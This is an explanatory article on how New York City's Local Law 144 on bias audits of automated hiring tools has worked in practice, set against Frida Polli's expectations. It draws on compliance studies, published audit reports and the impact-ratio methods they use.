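# New York City's hiring-algorithm audit law in practice, and what Frida Polli expected of it

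## What Polli expected, and what the law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Employers who screen people with it must have an independent auditor compare its results by sex and by race every year, post a summary of the audit online, and tell candidates that the software will assess them. The City Council passed the law by 38 votes to 4 on 10 November 2021. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2023, but the city revised its rules twice and began enforcement only on 5 July 2023 (Galdon Clavell and González-Sendino, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, 2025). *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, and found posted audits for 18 of 391 employers.

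Frida Polli was one of the law's public backers in the hiring industry. She spent about a decade as a neuroscientist at Harvard and MIT, earned an MBA at Harvard, and co-founded Pymetrics, a New York company that assesses job applicants by how they play short computer games. Harver, another hiring-technology company, bought Pymetrics in August 2022 and made Polli its chief data science officer.

### Polli's case for audits

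In January 2023 the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which wrote the law's rules and enforces it, held a hearing on a draft of those rules. Polli was ill, so a colleague read out her statement, which appears in the department's transcript, *DCWP Rules Hearing* (2023). Polli recalled telling the City Council more than two years earlier that many New York employers sincerely wanted a more diverse workforce. She thought they had too little public information to distinguish hiring tools built with fairness in mind from the rest, and that compulsory audits would supply it. She seems to have expected the audits to work through the market, with employers comparing figures and vendors (the companies that build and sell such tools) improving their products if their figures were bad.

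Polli made the case for the law to reporters in November 2021, just after the council vote. She told the Associated Press that the technology was "incredibly positive" but could do a lot of harm without more transparency (O'Brien, 2021, *A new bill would limit employers' use of A.I. hiring tools*). In HR Brew's *NYC passes new legislation targeting bias in automated hiring software*, she predicted that vendors who wanted clients in the city were "going to have to have an audit." In Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring* (2021), she said the law "could be a big moment for the responsible regulation of this field."

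The prediction about vendors leaves out the need for customers to refuse to buy without an audit. The law places its duties on employers and employment agencies, so it affects a vendor only if its customers make that demand.

Polli gave the fullest version of her view in The {Closed} Session's *AI and Bias in Hiring with Frida Polli*, a podcast episode from about April 2023. People kept asking her to prove that Pymetrics was less biased than the alternatives. She couldn't, because the industry had no common standard of proof and nobody had measured the alternatives. She compared this to air pollution, recalling that researchers spent ten years measuring the air before the United States set standards. She called mandated reporting "the lightest touch oversight" and saw it as a way to learn the "ground truth" before anyone argued about what to forbid. She said she had taken up regulation because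 she wanted the technology to spread and thought public distrust was holding it back.

She also had a commercial interest, though that doesn't make her argument wrong. O'Brien reported that her company, Pymetrics, lobbied for the bill, and that the bill favored firms like Pymetrics that already published fairness audits.

### The audit Pymetrics volunteered for

When Polli talked about audits, she had in mind the one that Pymetrics hired computer scientists at Northeastern University to do of its screening product in 2020. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues published the results the next year in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*.

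An employer using Pymetrics asked its best performers in a job, typically 50 to 100 people, to play twelve games. Pymetrics trained a model to distinguish their play from that of a comparison group, and the model then scored applicants who played the same games. Before releasing a model, Pymetrics ran it on past players who had volunteered their sex and race, usually more than 10,000 people, and compared pass rates by sex and by race.

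The benchmark was the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal guidelines from 1978. If one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the most-selected group, the gap suggests disparate impact and warrants a closer look. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral practice produces markedly different outcomes for different groups. Pymetrics' policy was to retrain or abandon any model that fell below the 80% threshold.

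Pymetrics paid for the audit. The auditors, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, write in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* that the company gave the money to their university as a grant, all of it up front, so that payment could not depend on the verdict. They published the contract and the budget, and kept the right to publish unfavorable findings after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem. They got unusual access in return for confidentiality: a day with the staff, internal manuals, the source code, and eight of the working files in which Pymetrics' data scientists build models. One file came with the complete data from a real client's project.

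The auditors examined five questions. They found that the code calculated the four-fifths test correctly for two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups, and that the models did not use race or sex as an input. They tried to get a biased model through by supplying doctored data about a client's employees, as a dishonest client might, and failed. When they looked at human error, they found that nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from uploading an untested model. Pymetrics relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second reviewer, which the auditors judged reasonable. They also examined missing data, because players skipped games at rates that differed between some groups. Pymetrics filled the gaps with median values, and other ways of filling them barely changed the fairness results.

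Wilson and colleagues were "comfortable stating that pymetrics passed the audit", but the audit had important limits. They had agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule as a standard or to test combined groups such as Black women. They did not examine whether the games predict job performance, and they could not directly check whether the past players in the bias test resembled real applicants. Polli and three of her employees co-authored the paper, though according to a footnote the company did not write or alter the audit's methods or results.

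So this was an in-depth inspection of a willing company against a standard the company had chosen. The city's law would require a different kind of audit, and critics saw problems with the law before it took effect.

### The warnings of 2021

Alexandra Givens, president of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, liked the idea of auditing for bias but complained in O'Brien's article that the city had adopted "a very weak and vague standard" for it. She argued that late changes to the bill left it requiring little more than civil rights law already did, and that an easy audit could give vendors a "fig leaf" for risky products. She also objected that the bill left out age and disability. Her colleague Matt Scherer told Axios that other lawmakers might treat such a narrow law as the standard by default.

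Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist who directs New York University's Center for Responsible AI, thought the best part of the bill was that it required telling candidates about the software. She was less sure of the audits, whose requirements she called rudimentary and "very easy to meet". In Fortune (2021) she raised the more basic question of whether the tools work at all. Comparing pass rates cannot answer it, because a program that picked applicants at random would, given enough of them, pass every group at about the same rate and appear fair.

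Polli knew a version of this objection and thought it silly. On the podcast, she argued that a developer with good data can build thousands of candidate models and keep one that is both accurate and fair, and that people who find they must choose between the two usually started with bad data. That may well be true of Pymetrics, but she was defending a way of building tools, and the law doesn't require vendors to use it or to show that their tools predict anything.

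### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to automated employment decision tools (AEDTs). City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), which collects the statute and DCWP's rules, defines an AEDT as a computational tool that uses artificial intelligence, machine learning, statistical models or data analytics to issue a score, classification or recommendation. The employer must also use that output to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The definition excludes spreadsheets and junk-mail filters.

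Most of the argument has been about "substantially assist". DCWP's final rule lists three ways to meet the definition, and any one is enough:

1. The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
2. The employer uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other.
3. The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a human decision.

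A recruiter who gives the software's score the same weight as the interview therefore needs no audit.

At the January 2023 hearing, Shea Brown, head of the auditing firm BABL AI, testified that employers very rarely use a tool as the only factor in a decision or to overrule people. He argued that most tools assist people, so employers could claim exemption. The law firm Sanford Heisler Sharp, which represents workers, made a similar point in the department's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023). It wrote that employers would describe any use of an algorithm as part of a holistic judgment, and that violations would be hard to uncover and harder to prove.

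Polli agreed with them. Her statement warned that the draft would exempt "many, if not most, hiring technologies", and that under it the city might see "no benefit from the initiative at all." She overstated one detail by saying that a tool had to fully override human decision makers, which was only one of three alternative tests. Still, the second test depends on how much weight an employer gives a score, which outsiders can seldom observe. DCWP broadened its definition of machine learning in the final rule and kept all three tests. The law that took effect was narrower than the one she had campaigned for, and she had warned in advance that the narrowing could make it ineffective.

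### What an employer must do

An employer whose tool meets the definition may use it only if an independent auditor has carried out a bias audit within the past year. The auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the tool, and must not work for or hold a financial stake in the vendor or the employer. The audit normally draws on records of the tool's real use. Several employers can share one audit of the same tool, as long as each contributes its own records or has never used the tool. If there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data and must explain where the data came from.

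The employer must then post the date of the audit and a summary of its results on the jobs section of its website, or link to them there, and keep them up for at least six months after it last uses the tool. The summary gives the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rates and the ratios for each group, along with the number of people whose sex or race the auditor did not know. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) later collected 44 such audit reports.

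The employer must also give candidates who live in the city a transparency notice at least ten business days before it uses the tool on them. The notice must explain that an AEDT will assess them, which qualifications and characteristics it will consider, and how to request a different selection process. DCWP's rule allows the employer to refuse that request.

A first violation costs up to $500, and each later one costs between $500 and $1,500. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, as is each failure to notify a candidate. An employer who used one unaudited tool for thirty days would face at most $44,000 in fines for the missing audit, a modest sum for a large company. The fines also depend on enforcement, and the state comptroller later judged the city's enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for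 employers* (2026).

### The impact ratio, and the missing pass mark

At the center of every bias audit is a number called the impact ratio. For a tool that selects candidates or sorts them into classes, the formula is:

**Impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group**

Some tools give scores instead. For these the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample, works out what share of each group scored above it (the group's scoring rate), and calculates:

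**Impact ratio = scoring rate of a group ÷ scoring rate of the highest-scoring group**

DCWP's rule includes a worked example of a tool that screens résumés. The tool selected 412 of 797 white applicants, or 51.7%, the highest rate of any racial or ethnic group. It selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, or 43.6%. Dividing 43.6 by 51.7 gives an impact ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants, just above the four-fifths line. The auditor repeats the calculation for men and women, and for combined groups such as Hispanic women. The Northeastern audit had left out these combined groups. An auditor may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify the omission and still report the group's size and rate.

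The law requires an employer to calculate the impact ratio and disclose it, but sets no minimum, whether 0.8 or any other figure. O'Brien had described the bill as banning tools unless an audit could show that they would not discriminate, but the enacted text contains no such condition. The rule's second example is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Its scoring rate is 25% for Asian women and 75% for the highest-scoring groups, an impact ratio of 0.33. DCWP offers the table as a model of a proper audit and attaches no consequence to it. An employer with such a ratio could keep using the tool under Local Law 144, though other anti-discrimination laws would still apply, and the statute preserves candidates' right to sue.

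Local Law 144 sets standards for audits but not for how fair a tool must be, and vendors can blur this distinction. The Pymetrics product, now Harver's, was audited under the law in July 2025. An introduction to BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025), apparently in Harver's words, says that the assessments "meet the required standards for fairness".

A fixed pass mark would also have had problems. In a comment on the first draft of the rules, posted on the department's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022), Fred Oswald of Rice University pointed out that the four-fifths rule gives odd results at the extremes. Selection rates of 1.5% and 2% fail it, although they differ by half a percentage point, while rates of 76% and 95% pass with a gap of 19 points. Liz O'Sullivan of the auditing firm Parity added that pooled figures can mislead, because a tool that is fair to nurses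 and unfair to engineers may show an acceptable ratio overall. Impact ratios therefore need careful interpretation, which the law leaves to whoever finds the published results.

Polli never set out a test of the law's success, and there is no known public comment from her on its results since enforcement began. Three questions for judging the law follow from what she did say, though they are not in her own words. The first is whether employers get audits and publish them, since she expected vendors to need audits and the public to see them. The second is whether the published audits reveal bias where it exists, since she wanted reporting to establish the ground truth. The third is whether anyone acts when an audit is missing or poor, since she hoped for responsible regulation.

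## How many employers posted audits

The main evidence on whether employers get and publish audits comes from *Null Compliance*, by Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues at Cornell University, the research institute Data & Society and the consumer group Consumer Reports. In autumn 2023 they had students look for audits the way a job seeker would. The city had been enforcing the law for less than four months when the searches began, so the results describe only the first months of enforcement.

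### The search

The researchers started with 568 employers that had hired Cornell graduates from the classes of 2021 and 2022. They added the country's top 100 internship providers and employers whose audits they had found in a pilot search that summer. They then dropped companies that had no US presence or were based far from New York, which left 511, and drew 391 of those at random.

The 155 searchers were students in a large Cornell lecture course, who earned extra credit and had an hour of training. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, they searched each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. They stopped after 30 minutes, about as long as the researchers thought a dedicated job seeker might spend. The students recorded anything that could plausibly be an audit or a transparency notice, and the researchers checked each one. Of the supposed audits, 31% were real. Consumer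 Reports then emailed the employers to ask what the team had missed. Twenty-six completed its survey, and the emails turned up two more audits.

The team found audit reports from 18 of the 391 employers, or about 5%, and transparency notices from 13, or about 3%. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Only 11 employers had posted both.

The count of 18 may overstate how common posted audits are among employers of this kind. The pilot had found audits from 14 employers, and the researchers put those employers on their list. If all 14 were among the 511, a random draw would have picked about 11 of them, so more than half of the 18 could be employers the team already knew about. But the two late finds show that trained searchers missed audits that existed. The students never submitted applications, so they could not see the notices that the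 law allows employers to email to applicants. Employers that recruit at Cornell mostly offer professional jobs, and the researchers caution that other parts of the job market may differ.

### What a job seeker would find

The law relies partly on applicants. In theory, they can apply elsewhere if an audit shows poor figures, and employers that lose applicants have a reason to choose fairer software. This works only if applicants can find and understand the audit.

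The students found the search slow and frustrating. On average they clicked through 19 pages looking for an audit and 17 looking for a notice, often without success. Many of these employers may have had nothing to find, so the failed searches don't prove that anyone was hiding anything. But the employers that did publish put the material in varied places, including page footers, drop-down menus and FAQs, often among privacy notices, diversity reports and pay audits.

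Some of the wording was also confusing. Students mistook several statements for transparency notices when the companies were saying that they did not use automated tools, or did not rely on them alone. An employer is not exempt just because it does not rely on a tool alone. One employer posted an audit under a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool was not an AEDT.

Most of the audits were PDFs of rates and ratios with little explanation. The researchers judged that none explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply. An applicant who avoids the software may face a human reviewer instead, and even a clear audit would not show which is more biased, because no law makes employers publish how biased their reviewers are.

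Polli's argument depended more on employers comparing vendors than on what applicants did. Employers have more time and expertise than applicants to compare audits, but they also have to find them in scattered PDFs because the city keeps no central collection.

### Null compliance

The team found no audit for the other 373 employers, yet the researchers refuse to call any of them violators. They use the term null compliance for this state of public knowledge, in which a missing audit cannot be called a violation because outsiders cannot tell whether the law applies. They give seven possible explanations:

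1. The employer does not use an AEDT.
2. It uses one but doesn't know about the law.
3. It uses one but has decided that the law does not cover it.
4. It accepts that the law applies and is still looking for an auditor or waiting for one.
5. It has had an audit done and is withholding the results to limit its legal risk.
6. It has had an audit done and sends its notices to candidates by email or post. (This would explain a missing notice but not a missing audit.)
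7. It has posted the material somewhere hard to find.

A job seeker who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law. The employer may not use a hiring algorithm the law covers, or it may be using one and hiding a finished audit, which is illegal.

The third explanation matters most, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and the law provides no formal way to challenge their decision. Of the 26 employers that completed the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. All 23 may be right, but the researchers could not check.

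Employers that use identical software can also have different duties. Two banks, for example, might lease the same program for scoring résumés. The first bank gives the score 40% of the weight in its hiring decisions, and gives an interview and a written test 30% each. Because the score outweighs each of the other factors, this bank needs a yearly audit. The second bank weights all three equally and needs none. The same résumé would get the same score at both banks, with any bias the program has, but only the first bank has to report on that bias.

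The second bank's exemption rests on its own description of how its managers decide, which outsiders can hardly check, as Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out. Employers' lawyers recognized this exemption early. In *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes in NYC's AI Bias Audit* (2024), the law firm Fisher Phillips told readers that employers fall outside the city's law as long as human managers play the predominant role in the decision.

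The city's law works mainly by making information public, so employers' discretion over whether it applies to them determines what information the public gets. The researchers accept that this discretion is not unusual, since regulators often let companies work out whether a rule applies to them. It also gives an employer that wants to avoid an audit a reason to rely less on the score, which may be a good thing.

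### The incentive to withhold

The researchers put the theoretical maximum fine for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. That figure is for one unaudited tool and excludes fines for failing to notify candidates. They compared it with the risk of a discrimination suit.

Federal law lets people sue over disparate impact. An employer that publishes an impact ratio below 0.8 gives a potential plaintiff useful evidence, calculated with the same formula that discrimination investigators would use. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, would normally need a complaint to obtain such figures. No federal safe harbor protects an employer that publishes them to comply with the city's law. A lawyer might therefore advise a client that breaking that law is the smaller risk. An employer could go further and never commission an audit, so that the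 figures don't exist.

The researchers say that a suit can cost much more than the fine, but the case they cite is a poor example. The tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle the EEOC's claim that its software rejected older applicants. That is less than a year of maximum fines, and the software screened people out directly by age, so it was not a typical disparate-impact case. Their argument still holds because few employers could expect to pay the maximum. Enforcement relied on complaints, and the researchers knew of no complaints when they published.

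There is some direct evidence that employers withheld audits. Several auditing firms told interviewers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post it. The researchers also know of an employer that took its audit down before the student searches began. An archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer may have removed the audit because it stopped using the tool in New York, but it did not answer the researchers' questions. Nearly all the ratios in the audits that stayed up were above 0.8, which is consistent with employers hiding bad results but also with the tools being fair.

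Since then the federal government has largely abandoned disparate impact. The EEOC closed its pending disparate-impact charges in September 2025, after an executive order that April, according to Lexology Pro's *Uncertain future of disparate impact* (2026). On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department announced a legal opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. The EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintentional discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

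This weakens the incentive to withhold audits but does not remove it. An employer now has much less to fear from the EEOC, but the Justice Department's opinion does not bind the courts. Lawyers and economists quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) said the opinion cannot protect employers from private suits or from states that enforce their own laws. One compliance lawyer warned clients against changing course too much, since the next administration might return to the old priorities. A posted audit might be more useful to a private plaintiff now that the EEOC is not gathering such evidence.

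The retreat could also leave fewer audits to post. Labor economists told Bloomberg Government that fewer new clients had requested broad statistical checks in recent years, and the article suggests that some employers may see less need for them under the new federal policy. Those checks are voluntary, while New York's audits are compulsory, but an employer that already doubts the city's law applies to it may also see less need for an audit.

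### An unknown denominator

The researchers could not turn the 5% figure into a compliance rate because they did not know how many of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers. The 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 employers used one, but 9% if 200 did. Surveys suggest that AI is common in recruiting, but the researchers found no reliable figure for the share of employers that use AEDTs. Some of the 18 employers may also have posted audits that the law did not require, to be safe or to improve their reputations.

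The study does not demonstrate widespread lawbreaking, but for the same reason, defenders of the law can't show that it works. They would need some idea of how many tools are in use, how many of them auditors have examined and whether the results improve over time. The posted audits come from employers that decided the law applied to them and were willing to publish, so they are a poor guide to the tools in use across the city.

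This is a problem for Polli's comparison with air pollution. Measuring the air before setting standards makes sense if the measurements are representative. *Null Compliance* cites research that found biased official readings where local politicians had a say in placing the monitors. Under Local Law 144, employers have a similar say over whether anyone measures their software.

The pilot search found audits posted by five vendors, although the law places no duty on them. Some employers posted the same report as their vendor, so the 18 employers' audits came to 13 distinct reports. These findings fit Polli's prediction that vendors would need audits to win clients in the city, at least for a few vendors.

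One company also told the researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for New York jobs, in order to comply with the law. The researchers think the law is most likely to bring about change this way, by making employers consider what their tools do and whether they need them. Dropping a tool ends any bias it caused, but whether applicants then face less discrimination depends on the people who make the decisions instead, and nobody has measured that.

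### Attempts to widen the law

The researchers propose defining the law's scope by what the software does. Any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking would need an audit, however the employer claimed to use it. Employers would also have to file their audits in one place, in a standard format. Both imaginary banks would then have to report, and an outsider would have a better chance of finding out which employers had not.

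State lawmakers tried to close the same gap with two bills in the 2023–24 session, which would have covered AI that merely assists a human decision and let applicants sue both employers and vendors. One of the bills did not get past committee (New York State Senate, *Assembly Bill A9315B*, 2024).

A newer bill, the New York State Senate's *Bossware and Oppressive Technology Act* (2026), appeared on 11 May 2026 and went to the Senate's Labor Committee. It defines an automated tool as one whose output serves "to assist or replace human decision making", without the word "substantially". The legislative session ended in early June, according to the law firm Seyfarth (2026), and there is no sign that the bill advanced before then.

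A broader bill, S1169, got further. The version published by the New York State Senate covers AI that is material to an important decision or "capable of altering the outcome". An equally weighted score can easily alter an outcome, so the second bank would lose its exemption. The bill would require developers and the companies that use their systems to file audits with a state department. Audits of the companies using the systems would have to evaluate accuracy and reliability, which would address Stoyanovich's question about whether the tools work. Courts could fine a developer up to $25,000 for each violation and a company using the system up to $10,000.

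The Senate passed an earlier version on 12 June 2025, but it died in the Assembly and returned to the Senate in January 2026. The last step listed in BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 1169* is the bill's referral to the Senate Finance Committee on 21 May 2026. None of these proposals has become law, so the exception for human involvement remains.

Widening the definition would require more employers to pay for audits, including some whose software makes little difference to whom they hire. It would also stop employers from avoiding audits by giving a score less weight. That seems a reasonable trade if the aim is to learn how these tools affect people, because the present rule leaves out many of the ways employers use them.

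One bill that passed both houses requires no bias audits, but it would make publicly traded companies, and businesses with more than 50 employees, report each year on how AI affects their hiring, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Moves Toward Mandate on Disclosing AI Impact in Hiring* (2026). These reports might give a rough idea of the missing denominator, the number of employers that use AI in hiring, but probably not of how much weight employers give its scores. In early September, lawmakers were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to act on the bill, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026). Seyfarth expected that the fate of bills passed in the session might stay uncertain until the end of December.

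## What the published audits show

Polli wanted reporting to establish the ground truth about hiring software. The best test of that hope is *Auditing the Audits* (2025), for which Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The six researchers, from the American Civil Liberties Union and three universities, concluded that the audits are inadequate as evaluations of potential bias, mainly because the figures leave out some people and some uses of the software.

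### The collection

The researchers spent hundreds of hours searching employers' careers pages, job descriptions and privacy policies, then auditors' websites, where finding one audit often led to several more. Some employers and auditors replaced each old audit with the new one at the same web address, so the researchers saved copies. They had to drop one report because it disappeared from its website before they saved it.

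The team collected 44 reports, posted by 31 organizations, some of them vendors. The reports contained 116 audits, counting each tool and each job position separately. Eleven firms did the audits. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each produced a fifth of the reports, and BABL AI produced 16%. The team found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, though nobody knows how many of those companies needed one.

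The law requires a new audit every year, but the researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers may have stopped using their tools, and the researchers may have missed some reports. Several of the successors appeared to reuse data from the same period as the year before, which would prevent them from showing whether the tools had improved.

### The ratios

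In 53% of the audits, at least one reported impact ratio was below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a nonwhite group's rate was less than four-fifths of the white rate. The other sets showed no clear pattern.

*Null Compliance* reports results that look much better. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the 13 distinct reports its researchers examined were below 0.8, or about 2.3%. The two findings are compatible, because this one counts low ratios and the other counts audits with at least one low ratio. A complete audit has 23 ratios, covering two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and the 14 combinations of them. If low ratios occurred at random at the 2.3% rate, about 42% of complete audits would still contain at least one.

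Few of the published ratios were low, perhaps because the tools are fair by this measure. Vendors know the four-fifths rule, and some build their models to satisfy it, as Pymetrics did. *Null Compliance* calls this unlikely to be the main reason, because auditors had told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, break the rule. Auditors make money from worry about bias, so their impressions should be discounted somewhat, but they have also seen audits that the public hasn't.

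Employers may instead be withholding the bad results. Some clearly withheld audits, but selective publication can't be the whole explanation, since half of the audits in the larger collection show a low ratio and were published anyway. Employers might still be willing to publish a slightly low figure for one small group while hiding anything worse, but this can't be checked without the unpublished audits.

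The remaining possibility is that the choice of data and measure hides differences, and the reports contain evidence for this. Each ratio is supposed to divide a group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, so none should exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits had at least one that did. Most of these were DCI's audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, in which DCI's way of combining data sometimes made a group other than the most-selected one the benchmark. For two tools from another vendor, HackerRank, being selected was bad for the applicant. One of them detects plagiarism, so a group with a high "selection rate" was doing worse.

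The exemption for groups that make up less than 2% of the data removed 20% of the ratios in the *Null Compliance* reports, most of them for Indigenous groups. Galdon Clavell and González-Sendino, whose company, Eticas, sells audits, want the city to abolish the exemption. The census figures they cite put Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders at about 0.04% of New Yorkers, so an audit whose data matched the city's population would not have to report their ratio. But a ratio based on a few people can vary widely by chance, and publishing it without a warning might mislead readers more than omitting it.

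### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Missing data is a bigger problem. Applicants don't have to give their race or sex, and auditors leave those who don't out of the ratios. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. *Biased Algorithms are Deciding Who Gets Hired*, written by McCormack and Schwarz for the New York Civil Liberties Union, describes an audit based on 10 million applications that left out almost 40 million others because the applicants' race was unknown.

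Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing people could move a ratio. They supposed that every unknown applicant belonged to one group, and worked out that group's selection rate if the tool had rejected all of them and if it had selected all of them:

**Lowest rate = known selected ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)**

**Highest rate = (known selected + unknown applicants) ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)**

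The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. When some applicants' race is unknown, the ratio can only be given as a range. In the city's worked example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%) and 51.7% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.84. Suppose there were also 100 applicants of unknown race, all of them in fact Black. If the tool rejected all 100, the Black selection rate would fall to 170 of 490, or 34.7%, and the ratio to 0.67. If the tool instead selected all 100, the ratio would rise to 1.07.

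On this assumption, 70% of the published ratios could actually be below 0.8. The researchers deliberately chose an extreme case and say it is unlikely to hold. When they assumed instead that the applicants whose race or sex was unknown had the same demographic mix as the rest, the share fell to 28%. Neither figure is an estimate of how many tools are biased, but they do mean that a reported ratio of 0.85 or 0.9 is weak evidence of fairness when demographic data is missing for many applicants.

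Some employers guessed at demographic data they lacked. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 people who worked on or around these audits, between July 2023 and January 2024. The interviewees reported that auditors often inferred race and sex from names, although the city's rules forbid it. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split, because the US population is about half male and half female. Others had never collected data on race or sex and argued that their tools therefore couldn't be biased.

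### Which records go into an audit

An auditor can also change the result by choosing which records to use. Cen and Alur note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the rules let an auditor leave out particular time periods if the report discloses this. The racial breakdowns in some published audits led Galdon Clavell and González-Sendino to suspect that the data did not come from New York. They want audits restricted to data from the previous 12 months and from hiring relevant to the city.

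Eticas exaggerates when it says companies could use any dataset, since the rules normally call for records of the tool's real use. It also sells software for complying with this law, so it has an interest in how the rules develop. But an auditor who spoke to Groves and colleagues had the same worry, saying the guidance gives so little detail about sampling that a dishonest firm could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results."

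About three-quarters of the reports used real records, 16% used test data, and the researchers couldn't tell which the rest used. Some of the test data was worthless. In at least one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random-number function, so any two large groups would score about the same whatever the real tool did. Another audit's test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

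### Pooling

Sharing an audit helps a small employer, which may have too few applicants for meaningful statistics, but combining several employers' records can also hide discrimination completely. Suppose that two employers use the same tool and each has 100 male and 100 female applicants:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio of the less-selected sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 (women) |
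| Employer B | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 (men) |
| Pooled | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each employer's own ratio is far below the four-fifths threshold. In the pooled audit, men and women are both selected at a rate of 40%, so the ratio is 1. Both employers could post the pooled audit, and a woman applying to employer A would see no sign that the tool selects men there at a much higher rate.

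Real differences will seldom cancel out so neatly. A more common problem is probably that a large employer's records outweigh a small one's. Employers also use the same software differently. In McCormack and Schwarz's example, one employer interviews anyone whose résumé a tool scores above five out of ten, and another interviews only those who score nine or more. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data was in the audit it had posted. They found many identical figures in the reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on HireVue tools, and thought pooled data was a plausible reason.

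A pooled audit may still help an employer choose between vendors, the use Polli cared about most, because it shows how a tool performs across many customers. It provides much less evidence about whether any one customer is treating its applicants fairly.

### The trouble with the median

The impact ratio for a scoring tool compares the share of each group that scores above the median, as if the employer passed half of its applicants. Many employers pass far fewer. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only applicants who score above 90, and those are 20 men and 5 women, the ratio that matters to the applicants is 0.25.

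In *Local Law 144* (2023), Filippi, Zannone and colleagues looked for this effect in real data. They work for Holistic AI, one of the two busiest auditors under the law. A recruitment company had trained ten models to score candidates from 0 to 100 and treated 50 as the pass mark. Using records of 77,460 candidates, the researchers compared each model's ratios at the median with those at the real pass mark, once for sex and once for ethnicity, for a total of 20 comparisons.

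For four of the 20 models, the two methods disagreed about whether any group's ratio fell below 0.8. In three of the four, a group's ratio was below 0.8 at the real pass mark but not at the median. For one of these models, the ratio for candidates of more than one ethnicity was 0.88 at the median and 0.78 at the pass mark. For another, the drop was only from 0.80 to 0.79. In the fourth case, a ratio was below 0.8 only at the median, which made the model look worse than it was in use. The median was usually a fair guide for this company, whose pass mark was in the middle of the scale, but an employer that takes only the top few percent could get very different results.

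The simplest remedy is to calculate the ratio at the employer's actual cut-off. When there is no fixed cut-off, Filippi and colleagues suggest calculating it at every possible cut-off and reporting either the average or the share of cut-offs at which the ratio reaches 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues also want auditors to report disparities across the whole range of scores.

### Who counts as an auditor

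The law specifies whom an auditor must be independent of, but not what training or methods an auditor needs. Of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed, some prepared companies for audits under the law, some carried out the audits, some advised on fixing the problems identified, and some certified that another firm had done an audit properly. Several did more than one of these jobs.

Interviewees disagreed about whether the same firm should sell preparation services and conduct the audit. Two who sold preparation services refused to call themselves auditors because they thought an auditor should give a verdict and no advice. Others thought working closely with a client improved the audit, since many clients' records were in poor shape. Two interviewees pointed to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a federal law that bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies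 they audit. Local Law 144 has no such detailed ban, and many interviewees had audited companies they already had dealings with. In the first months, some employers used another of their own departments as the auditor, although the rules exclude anyone who works for the employer.

Auditors also complained that data was hard to get. Vendors often hold the records even though the legal duty falls on the employer, and they worried about exposing trade secrets or sensitive information. One auditor described the vendor as the only adversary in the process and said the team had to be "kind of aggressive" to get what it needed. Others said that non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers blocked access. Clients could also be difficult when the results were bad. One auditor compared their reactions to the stages of grief, starting with the hope that they had sent the wrong file.

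Some interviewees saw some good in the law. One called it "the first pancake", which always comes out badly but has to come before the better ones. Another said the audits had got clients talking about how they used AI. Not every firm that had published an audit agreed to an interview, so the study may miss some auditors' experience. However, its account of missing and withheld data matches the audit reports.

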